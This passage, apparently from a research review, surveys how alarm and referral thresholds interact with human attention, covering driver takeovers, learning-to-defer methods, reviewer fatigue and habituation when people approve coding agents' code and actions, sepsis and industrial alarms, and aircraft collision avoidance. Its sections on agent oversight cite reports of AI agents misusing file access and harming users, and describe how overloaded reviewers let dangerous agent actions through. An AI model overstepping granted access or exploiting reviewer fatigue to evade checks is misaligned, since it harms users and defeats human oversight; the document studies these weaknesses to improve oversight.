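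The owner of a reliable car might go for months without an urgent request, and then get one while absorbed in a film. The meta-analysis found that an earlier takeover in the same experiment makes drivers faster, so a driver with no recent practice should be slower than the published averages, though nobody knows by how much. The driver may also have forgotten what the sound means, or trust the car so completely that the request seems like a mistake. Studies of about 20 people, a common size in this field, would rarely include the one driver in 100 who determines whether a time budget is safe. Martens and Zhang (2020) similarly point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the meta-analysis averages means, whereas collisions are outliers.

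Data from real cars don't settle the question yet. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the simulator figure. Many of those drivers were probably test drivers, whose job was to watch the road. Wang and Zhou's drivers were also meant to be watching, and many took over without any request. Records from ordinary owners driving at Level 3 would help most. UN Regulation 157 requires each car to log its transition demands and minimum risk manoeuvres, so manufacturers could count how often drivers fail to respond in time, including drivers who had not heard a request for months.

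## When an AI system refers a decision to a person

When a self-driving car refers a decision to its driver, the driver has seconds to respond. A fraud filter or a coding agent can usually wait for an answer, but a reviewer can consider only a limited number of cases a day. The system therefore needs a rule for which cases to refer, and the best rule depends on the reviewer's skill and workload.

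### Which cases to refer

In selective prediction, a model decides a case itself when its confidence is above a threshold and abstains otherwise. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong decision and d for an abstention, the model should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than d. If d is 0.2, it refers every case where its confidence is below 80%.

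This rule doesn't account for whether the person would do better. Learning to defer also estimates the person's chance of being right, usually from past decisions, and refers a case only when that chance is higher than the model's. The two methods can lead to different decisions, as in these invented cases.

| Model's chance of being right | Person's chance of being right | Selective prediction (80% threshold) | Learning to defer |
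|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | Refers | Model decides |
| 90% | 98% | Model decides | Refers |
| 97% | 95% | Model decides | Model decides |

When errors have different costs, the system should compare expected costs instead of chances of being right. Let P be the probability of danger, such as a fraudulent application or a harmful command. H and F are the reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate on cases of this kind, and R is the cost of the reviewer's time. The expected costs are

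- deciding alone: the smaller of P × C_M and (1 − P) × C_FA
- referring: P × (1 − H) × C_M + (1 − P) × F × C_FA + R

An AI system should refer a decision to a person when the expected loss from referring it is lower than the expected loss from deciding alone. Suppose a coding agent is about to run a command, and the loss is 1 for a review, 10 for blocking a safe command, and 50 for allowing a harmful one. The system then allows commands that are very likely safe, blocks those that are very likely harmful, and refers the rest.

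| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Refer when the probability of harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 90% | 10% | 4% to 57% |
| Tiring | 60% | 20% | 9% to 25% |
| Exhausted | 50% | 30% | 14% to 19% |

The system's evidence is the same in every row. The band shrinks because a tired reviewer adds less.

### When reviewers run short of time

When a reviewer's queue is full, taking on a new case means leaving another unreviewed, so R should include the value of the lost review. If that raises R from 1 to 3, the fresh reviewer's band narrows to 9–43%. A system can get the same result by ranking the day's cases by the expected saving from a review and referring them from the top until the reviewers' time runs out.

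With several analysts, ranking isn't enough, because the best analyst for one case may be the only good one for another. Alves and colleagues therefore propose DeCCaF, which allocates a whole batch of cases at once. One model estimates the probability of fraud, another estimates each analyst's chance of being right, and a solver searches for the lowest-cost allocation within each analyst's daily limit.

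A test of DeCCaF used a million synthetic applications for bank accounts, 1.1% of them fraudulent, and teams of nine simulated analysts. DeCCaF reduced errors, weighted by how bad they were, by 8.4% on average, apparently compared with a rival deferral method. In one of six settings, where a missed fraud counted 88 times as much as a false alarm and the system raised fewer alerts, DeCCaF did no better than assigning cases at random. At that weighting, its estimates of which analysts would be right were no better than chance. The test gave each analyst and the fraud model about a tenth of the cases, so it shows how well DeCCaF allocates cases but not how many a bank should refer.

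Two systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's, probably because the second system's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

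### When reviewers tire

DeCCaF treats an analyst's last case of the day the same as the first. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models referrals as a queue, assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and lists fatigue as a topic for future work. If reviewers do tire, each referral leaves them less able to judge the next one, an effect that neither approach accounts for.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) builds this effect into a method called FALCON. The simulated person's performance improves over the first few cases and then declines along an S-shaped curve. FALCON counts the cases it has referred in the session and learns by trial and error which cases to refer within a fixed limit on referrals. The table shows its accuracy on a set of photographs, averaged across all possible divisions of work between the person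 and the AI.

| How fast the simulated person tires | FALCON | Best of four methods that ignore fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Normally | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Rapidly | 72.4% | 67.4% |

FALCON also did better than the other methods with a fatigue curve taken from real radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. But the cases in this test were images of colon tissue, and the program generated the simulated person's mistakes at random.

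Referring more cases to a person can lower overall accuracy, as some arithmetic with the radiologists' figures shows. Suppose a person's accuracy falls steadily from 78% to 66% over 100 cases, and an AI gets 70% of the same cases right. The person averages 72%, so a rule based on averages would refer all 100. After about 67 cases, however, the person is less accurate than the AI, and each further referral lowers the total. Leaving the remaining cases to the AI gives 72.7 correct decisions instead of 72, so the mistake hardly matters when fatigue is this gradual.

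In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) finds a much larger effect for coding agents by assuming that reviewers tire much faster. An AI model scored the risk of 125 possible agent actions, and the system referred those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer was perfect for a fixed number of reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. This decline is about 17 times as fast as the radiologists'.

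| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the system refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

As an AI system refers more of its actions to a person, safety rises at first because fewer dangerous actions go through unseen. Beyond some point safety falls, because safe actions take up too much of the reviewer's attention.

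The analysis uses measured risk scores but a simulated reviewer, and Turan says that the shape of the result follows from the assumed fatigue. The order of the actions also seems to matter. If dangerous actions were spread evenly through the list, referring everything would let through about 61%, 52% and 36% of them. The table shows higher percentages, so the dangerous actions probably came late, when the simulated reviewer was already tired. Of the 125 actions, 83 counted as dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary work.

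Even without fatigue, too many referrals do harm if reviewers have a fixed amount of time and can't tell which referrals to look at first. The nurse with time for only 1,000 checks, for example, found far fewer dangers when the monitor gave more alarms than she could check.

### People who review code from AI agents

Records from public software projects can show how reviewers change with experience. Before a project accepts new code, a person usually reviews it and approves it, comments on it or asks for changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects over about seven months in 2025. Each of the 400 reviewers had reviewed at least ten such submissions. The researchers sorted the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience at the time.

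| | Least experienced tenth | Most experienced tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Comments per review fell by 22%. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each reviewer's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. About half of the reviewers approved more often, 28% approved less often, and the rest did not change.

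Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations. The submissions did not get smaller, so easier reviews are an unlikely cause. In a separate regression for each reviewer, experience predicted approval but the calendar date did not. This check is weak because a reviewer's experience and the date always increase together, and some reviewers had only ten reviews with which to separate their effects.

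In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Reviewers were therefore not becoming more lenient in general.

The reviewers may have been right to approve more of the agents' code. The agents received updates during 2025 that may have improved their code, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They favour habituation, in which reviewers inspect less out of habit, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, because it gives reviewers less to comment on. The median time to complete a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this doesn't rule out either explanation, since most of that was probably time in the queue. To separate the two, researchers would need to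 count the defects that later appeared in approved code, or plant known faults and see who found them.

Even if the code improved, reviewers' work may not have become easier. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that inspectors miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, and that AI also increases the number of submissions. If submissions triple while the rate of harmful approvals halves, the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

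*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites more direct evidence of missed faults, from a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. Participants felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could expose a particular fault.

### Requests for permission

Coding agents also stop to ask for permission, for example before they run a command or change a file. Some of these actions have effects that never appear in the finished code, so reviewing the code later can't catch them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more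 often than others, perhaps because people who use agents heavily also hear about more incidents.

A quick approval isn't necessarily a mistake, since many requests are harmless. Wu and colleagues also cite usage records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often than less experienced users did. Some may have stopped judging each request and begun watching the work as a whole.

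Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined cases in which something had gone wrong, or could have. They collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, including 158 incidents of confirmed harm. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request did not give enough information for a sensible decision. A request may show a short command that starts a script, for instance, without showing what the script will do to the user's files. (Some reports had both problems.)

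People who set an agent to approve everything often do so to avoid hundreds of requests in a session, much as people silence a monitor. The reports can't show how often this leads to harm, because people don't post complaints about sessions that went well. Zhong and colleagues also found that the software around the model contributed to more reports (218) than user review did, so careful users would not have prevented all of the harm.

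### Alert loads in computer security

Security analysts have faced the same problem for longer. Their software flags possible attacks, and they decide which alerts to investigate. Published figures for the number of alerts differ enormously:

- Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, quote a 2023 report by Vectra AI, a company that sells threat-detection software. It gives an average of 4,484 alerts a day per team, of which 67% receive no action and 83% are false.
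- *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) gives more than 17,000 a week for a typical large organisation, or about 2,400 a day, with over 51% considered false.
- *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 a day and the largest at nearly 1,000, but also notes reports of well over 10,000.

These are second-hand figures for organisations that differ in size and in what they count as an alert. The load can exceed what people can handle. At five minutes each, 4,484 alerts would occupy 47 analysts for an eight-hour day.

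*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites a measurement from inside one large security centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. That is far below the 17% of true alerts that Vectra's figure implies, probably because an alert can correctly report a suspicious event that turns out to be harmless. With a PPV of 0.01%, an analyst with no other evidence should ignore an alert unless a miss is about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, which it might be for a serious break-in.

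### Fewer, clearer and more useful requests

The most promising way to reduce requests is to make mistakes reversible, because a harmful command does less damage if the user can undo it. In the coding agent example, if the damage falls from 50 to 5, the system should consult a fresh reviewer only when the probability that a command is harmful reaches 36%, rather than 4%.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system on this principle. It holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them, and asks in advance only about sensitive access, such as reading a password, because a leak can't be undone. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8; in the other 3, the changes stayed in the temporary area for the user to judge. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer requests to the user. The user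 must still spot any bad change in the final list, which may be long.

Some experimental evidence also supports choosing requests more carefully. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which, at a false-positive rate of 1%, referring selected cases detected about 15% more problems than spreading the same human effort over every case.

Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the alert threshold to the reviewer's workload. Their example is a sailor who monitors a submarine's computer network alongside other duties. The system would estimate the sailor's workload from the boat's depth, manoeuvres and nearby traffic, and hold back minor alerts when the sailor was busy. But an intrusion would do the most harm at those times, so the system would also lower the threshold whenever the boat's outside connections made an attack more likely. Nobody has tested whether these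 workload estimates predict how well people review alerts.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports a laboratory test of better explanations, in which 80 volunteers each used one of four displays to approve or deny an agent's actions. Two displays contained the same facts, but one listed them by time and the other arranged them around the combined consequences of the agent's actions, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the arrangement. Each person made only 12 decisions, however, so the experiment can't show whether people would still read the explanation at the 300th request.

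Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals a second time, but tested neither. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also recommend rotation, along with deliberate pauses that make people think, based on earlier research into automation. A trial of rotation would need to measure the effect of losing reviewers who know an agent well, since they may also know where it tends to fail.

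### Keeping reviewers in practice

Reviewers can also lose the skill they need to judge the cases referred to them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their hospitals introduced an AI aid, and in 22.4% afterwards. The colonoscopy study was observational, so a change in patients or effort could also explain the drop.

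Gan and Gan use a signal detection model to show why an organisation might knowingly let its staff lose skill. While an automated checker works well, human skill adds little, so paying for practice seems wasteful. In their example, an organisation with an excellent checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails. An organisation with a weaker checker keeps its staff in practice, and detects 86.8% while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. These figures come from the model, not from any real organisation. Staff can recover part of the loss by lowering their threshold for flagging an error during a failure. In the model, accepting a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% raises detection from 21.5% to 50.6%.

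In some industries, the law requires practice. Licensed reactor operators in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. In a test of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total experience was. The European Union's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk AI systems to be competent and trained, but Gan and Gan note that it doesn't specify how they should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

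## How thresholds are set in practice

An alarm threshold is the amount of evidence required before a system interrupts its operator. Designers usually set it in one of three ways, each of which leaves something out.

| Procedure | What it needs | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| State how much worse a miss is than a false alarm | Accurate probabilities, and agreement on the harm of each error | Whether anyone has time for the alarms |
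| Fix a budget of alarms that a person can handle | An estimate of how long each alarm takes | How many dangers go undetected |
| Tune on past or simulated cases until experts accept the result | Realistic cases, and experts who can judge them | The cost ratio that the experts have in effect applied |

### From a false-alarm rate to alarms per hour

A cap on the false-alarm rate, as in the Neyman-Pearson rule, becomes a budget that a person can judge only when the designer converts it into alarms per hour:

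false alarms per hour = false-alarm rate × safe judgements per hour / average number of judgements that one alarm lasts

Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, measured how many false alarms result from different caps on the false-alarm rate in a system that uses roof microphones to warn drivers of vehicles hidden around a corner. Caps of 1%, 2% and 5% gave 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour. The software updates ten times a second, so a rate of 2% would mean 720 false judgements an hour. The count of only 107 alarms suggests that each lasted six or seven updates on average.

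Even at the strictest cap, a driver would hear a false alarm about once a minute. The rates are rough because the test included only 0.103 hours (just over six minutes) of recordings without a hazard. The rates for the three settings are based on about 6, 11 and 27 false alarms, and the 95% interval for the middle setting runs from 19 to 214 an hour. The recordings also came from blind junctions, where drivers spend little of their time.

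Designers can also start with an acceptable rate of false alerts and calculate the threshold from it. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a study of data centres in space, considers software that tests 100,000 sensor channels once a second, or 8.64 billion tests a day. To keep false alerts to one every ten days, the false-alarm rate per test must be below about 1 in 86 billion, which requires a threshold of 6.79 standard deviations. If the noise were independent from one second to the next, a fault that shifted a reading by three standard deviations would then take nearly four hours, on average, to cross the threshold. The study therefore recommends combining evidence over time and across sensors, and using simple hard limits only for immediate dangers.

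### Cost ratios: decision curves and sepsis alerts

Decision-curve analysis is a standard way for medical researchers to evaluate a test without agreeing on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The method, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, calculates how much good the test does at each ratio of those harms that a reasonable doctor or patient might choose. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains it.

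The method starts from the threshold probability, p_t, which is the lowest probability of disease at which someone would want to intervene. By the cost rule, a p_t of 10% means that a miss is nine times as bad as an unnecessary intervention. The net benefit per patient is

net benefit = hit rate × base rate − false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

The last fraction converts false alarms into the same unit as hits. A net benefit of 0.03 is equivalent to finding three cases per 100 patients with no false alarms.

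Vickers and colleagues use the example of men who have a raised result on a blood test for prostate cancer. Of these men, 10% have a dangerous cancer, and a second test has a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Applying the formula to this test gives:

| Threshold probability | A miss counts as | Biopsy after a positive second test | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
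| 5% | 19 unnecessary biopsies | 0.035 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.018 | −0.125 | 0 |

A man who considers a missed cancer 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy should skip the second test and have the biopsy. At the other two ratios, he would do better to follow the test result. Doctors who disagree about the ratio can therefore still agree to use the test if it has the highest net benefit throughout the range they consider reasonable.

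Few developers seem to do this calculation. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of prediction models for heart surgery, found that decision-curve analysis was still uncommon.

A threshold probability also means little if the model's probabilities are wrong. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* tested an emergency-department alert for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill. The alert sounded at a predicted probability of 5%, which implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. It caught 76.4% of cases, with a PPV of 5.8% and a median of 9.64 false alerts a day. Comparing these results with the study's results for a 4% threshold implies that only 1% to 2% of patients with a predicted probability of 4% to 5% had sepsis. If the model overestimated the risk as much just above 5%, the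 hospital was in practice treating a miss as far worse than 19 false alarms.

The most widely used sepsis alerts in American hospitals come from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* recounts that a 2021 validation at the University of Michigan found Epic's original model caught only 33% of cases, with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 12%. Epic released a second version in 2022, which 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using by August 2025. More than 100 organisations still used the original at that time.

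Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The researchers set the threshold in each health system so that the alert caught 60% of sepsis cases. This makes the health systems comparable but doesn't show how the model performed at the thresholds the hospitals used. In the table, the two rows marked with an asterisk are calculated from the published rates.

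| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV, counting each visit once | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of visits with an alert* | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| Alerts to check for each case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Cost of a miss, in false alarms, at which the alert is worth using* | 7 to 49 | 3 to 32 | 3 to 65 | 4 to 130 |

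Staff would do better to ignore the alert if the true ratio is below the range in the last row, and to act on every patient if it is above that range. Whether the ratio falls inside the range depends on what staff are expected to do when the alert fires. If a nurse only has to check the patient for a minute, a missed case of sepsis is surely more than 49 times as bad as a needless check, so Michigan should use a lower threshold. If staff respond with powerful antibiotics, a false alarm does more harm and a higher threshold makes sense.

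The new version is clearly better, since the original had a positive predictive value of only 7% to 14% when both caught 60% of cases. But the 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score for them. They made up 30% of cases at Michigan, so the alert caught only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's sepsis model without local adjustment, using a threshold score of 25, which Epic suggests as a starting point. In three Boston-area hospitals, the model caught 62% of sepsis cases with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 14.5%. If the alerts had been switched on, they would have flagged about 58 hospital stays a day, of which eight involved sepsis. When the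 researchers judged the alerts hour by hour, counting one as true only if sepsis began within the next eight hours, PPV fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to reduce the load on staff. Wong and colleagues found that muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but left positive predictive value (PPV) low. In the Boston data, muting cut the area under the ROC curve from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than guessing. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that a false alert soon after admission often silenced a later true one.

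An alert with a low PPV can still be useful. In a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth (Tarabichi et al., 2022), staff treating one group saw a flag from an early-warning system for sepsis, and a pharmacist also received a notification. Patients in this group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under usual care, and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial can't separate the effect of the flag from that of the pharmacist, but sending alerts to someone with time to act on them may matter as much as the threshold.

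The net benefit calculation leaves out that time. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers therefore propose calculating the net benefit achievable with limited resources.

### Alarm budgets in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants start with the operator's time when they set alarm thresholds. Their two main guides are EEMUA 191, from a British association of companies that use industrial equipment, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises the targets for one operator's console in the third edition of EEMUA 191 and the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2.

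| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, normal operation | About 1, with 2 as the upper limit |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood (more than 10 in ten minutes) | Below 1% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a day or more | Below 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) |
| Low, medium and high priority | 80%, 15% and 5% |

(EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is a fourth edition of the guide.)

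The target for normal operation is one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day, based on the assumption that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process respond. Emerson, a control-system maker, sets a looser target of fewer than 288 a day and calls for action above 432.

The limit of ten during an upset has some experimental support. In *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, Reising and Montgomery (2005) describe an earlier analysis of video of operators in a training simulator, which estimated that each alarm took about 49 seconds. If operators should be busy no more than 80% of the time, they can handle about one alarm a minute.

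Later tests at Louisiana State University suggest that the limit is cautious. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports that students responded as quickly to ten alarms in ten minutes as to one, but slowed at 20. Professional refinery and pipeline operators then worked for an hour at rates of 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. They took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where low-priority alarms began to pile up. At those speeds, the 80% rule would allow about 18 to 25 alarms in ten minutes. But the operators had nothing else to do, whereas in a real upset they would also have to run the plant and talk to colleagues.

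Many plants exceed these limits. Reising and Montgomery studied 37 consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants, mostly in North America. About a third averaged less than one alarm in ten minutes, and another quarter averaged between one and two. Every console had at least one ten-minute period with ten or more alarms, and 24 had at least one with more than 100. The sample favoured better consoles, but the averages included upsets, which made normal operation look worse. An earlier British survey found an average of about five alarms in ten minutes.

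The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives much higher averages of 1,200 alarms a day in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power. The figures come from Matrikon, which sold alarm-management software and so had a reason to emphasise the problem. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* reports a similar problem on ships, where fewer than half of 11 vessels kept below 30 alarms an hour. That rate is already five times the target for a plant in normal operation.

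A few alarms often cause most of the alarm load. In one petrochemical plant that the Energy Institute describes, nine alarms produced 85% of all alarm activity, and one of them sounded 921 times in a week. Engineers removed a quarter of the plant's alarms and changed another 15%, which cut the average alarm rate by 26%.

A budget counts true and false alarms alike, so a plant can meet it by silencing useful alarms. To avoid this, a team reviews each alarm and decides whether it is needed and how urgent it is, a process called rationalisation. Alarms can also be a problem even when their average rate looks acceptable. Before the 1998 explosions at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them. That is two to three every ten minutes, about the average for Reising and Montgomery's consoles.

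Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, designed an experiment that can test whether rationalising alarms helps people respond. They divided 92 participants into four equal groups, all working in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The first group had the original alarms, and the second had rationalised ones. The third had rationalised alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these and an AI adviser. Each participant dealt with three faults, one of which set off an alarm flood. Comparing each group with the next isolates the effect of each change. However, most participants were chemical engineering students, who may need more help than experienced operators.

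### Tuning collision avoidance: TCAS and ACAS X

Aviation authorities tune collision warnings using large numbers of encounters between aircraft. TCAS II, the system on most airliners, tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. It first gives pilots a traffic advisory to look for the other aircraft, and then a resolution advisory to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.

The alert thresholds in TCAS II are mainly times until two aircraft are at their closest. According to the FAA's *Introduction to TCAS II, Version 7.1* (2011), the system issues a resolution advisory 15 seconds before that point at the lowest altitudes where it gives one, and up to 35 seconds before at cruising altitude. The designers accepted less warning near the ground, where aircraft routinely fly close together, to avoid frequent interruptions.

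Like controllers' conflict-alert software, TCAS has no access to the pilots' intentions, so some of its alerts are unnecessary. For example, an aircraft may be climbing at 3,000 feet a minute, and its pilots plan to level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft. Thirty-five seconds before it would reach the other aircraft's altitude, it still has 750 feet to climb to its assigned level. TCAS may give an advisory at that point because it projects the climb past that level.

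In 2007, Kuchar and Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported about one resolution advisory for every 116 flight hours in the airspace around Boston, or nine a day. Very few of those aircraft can have been about to collide. The usual measure of safety is the risk ratio, which researchers estimate by simulating the same encounters with and without the system:

risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system / probability without it

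In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A risk ratio of 0.1 means the system prevents nine in ten of these events. A designer can lower the ratio by alerting earlier, but this also produces more advisories on safe flights.

ACAS X, the successor that Lincoln Laboratory developed for the FAA, makes this trade-off explicit. Its designers work in a loop:

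1. They model how aircraft are likely to move and how pilots are likely to respond.
2. They assign a cost to a near mid-air collision, and much smaller costs to each alert and each change of instruction.
3. A computer works backwards from the closest approach to find the advisory, or silence, with the lowest expected cost in every situation.
4. They simulate the resulting rules on many encounters and count collisions and unnecessary alerts.
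5. Pilots, controllers and engineers examine the results. If they object, the designers change the costs and start again.

The calculation in the third step is

J(s) = the lowest, over all advisories a, of [cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ given s and a) × J(s′)]

Here s is the current situation, s′ is a possible situation a moment later, and J is the expected cost from then on. A system that stays silent now can still alert a second later, so the formula includes the value of waiting, which the simple cost rule leaves out.

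The loop in effect combines a cost ratio with expert judgement. The designers adjust the costs until the system's behaviour looks right, so the costs aren't estimates of how bad a collision or a needless climb would be. In simulations, ACAS X gave fewer alerts than TCAS and also reduced the risk of collision, rather than trading one for the other. But those results are only as reliable as the encounter models, and a system tuned repeatedly on one set of encounters may do worse on others.

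### Who chooses, and who pays for mistakes

Whoever sets a threshold often bears only some of the consequences. If a manufacturer is blamed for a monitor's misses, but not for the true alarms that nurses ignore among hundreds of false ones, it has a reason to set the threshold low, even if more patients are harmed as a result.

The evidence that fear of blame affects alarm settings is mostly indirect. In the Energy Institute's figures, 35% of alarms in actual plants have high priority, compared with the recommended 5%. Fear of blame could explain this, because nobody gets into trouble for calling an alarm urgent, but so could engineers setting priorities one at a time without a common rule. After explosions killed two people at its Longford plant, Esso blamed the operators, but a royal commission held the company responsible for failing to train them properly. The case shows that a company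 may try to pass the blame to operators, but not that this affected the alarm settings. Comparing the settings of the same product in places with different liability rules would provide stronger evidence.

Companies also have reasons to set a threshold high when false alarms hurt them. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking is one example. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected to the US braking standard partly because cars would brake earlier than other drivers expect. Customers notice needless braking and can blame the carmaker, whereas an extra false alarm on a hospital ward is hard to trace to anyone's decision.

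Epic lets each health system set its own threshold and adjust the model to its own patients, though it suggests a score of 25 for a first evaluation. This puts the decision closer to the people who answer the alerts, but it also moves responsibility to hospitals that may lack the staff to test the model. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without validating them locally.

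British regulators have tried to stop companies from using alarms as a cheap substitute for a safer plant. Before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, two operators received 275 alarms in about 11 minutes. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) concluded that a plant should have no more alarms than an operator can monitor, and that its ultimate safety should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, by a former HSE inspector, adds that a signal should not be an alarm if nobody can define what the operator should do about it.

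An international standard fixes the logic of aircraft collision avoidance systems, so no manufacturer can lower the alert threshold to protect itself or raise it to please an airline. The common standard also lets two aircraft coordinate their manoeuvres, but corrections are slow because regulators and industry have to agree on them first.

### Checking the threshold after installation

Whichever procedure sets the threshold, the conditions behind it can change. The most obvious thing to track is PPV, but a fall in PPV can have different causes. Take the MetroHealth sepsis figures, scaled to 1,000 visits:

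| | Alerts | True alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| At installation | 54 | 11 | 20% |
| Sepsis becomes half as common | 49 | 5 | 11% |
| The false-alarm rate doubles | 97 | 11 | 11% |

In the second row, the model works as before, and the hospital may only need a higher threshold. In the third row, there is a problem with the evidence, such as a change in how laboratories record a result. The number of alerts distinguishes the two cases, so a hospital needs to track it alongside PPV.

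Neither number measures misses. Finding them requires checking for danger in cases where the alarm did not sound. At Michigan, about 2% of visits without an alert involved sepsis, so reviewing 500 such visits would find about ten missed cases. That is enough to detect a large decline in the alarm's performance, but not a small one.

An identical product still needs its own check at each new site. Catching 60% of sepsis cases took a score threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Xu and Sankar left out one of five road junctions at a time to test the threshold separately from the sound classifier. With the threshold set at the other four junctions, the system still caught 86% of hidden vehicles at the fifth, with 97 false alarms an hour. When they also retrained the classifier without the fifth junction, the system caught 76%, with 282 false alarms an hour. When the car carrying the microphones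 was moving, the system caught only 29% under the same 2% cap.

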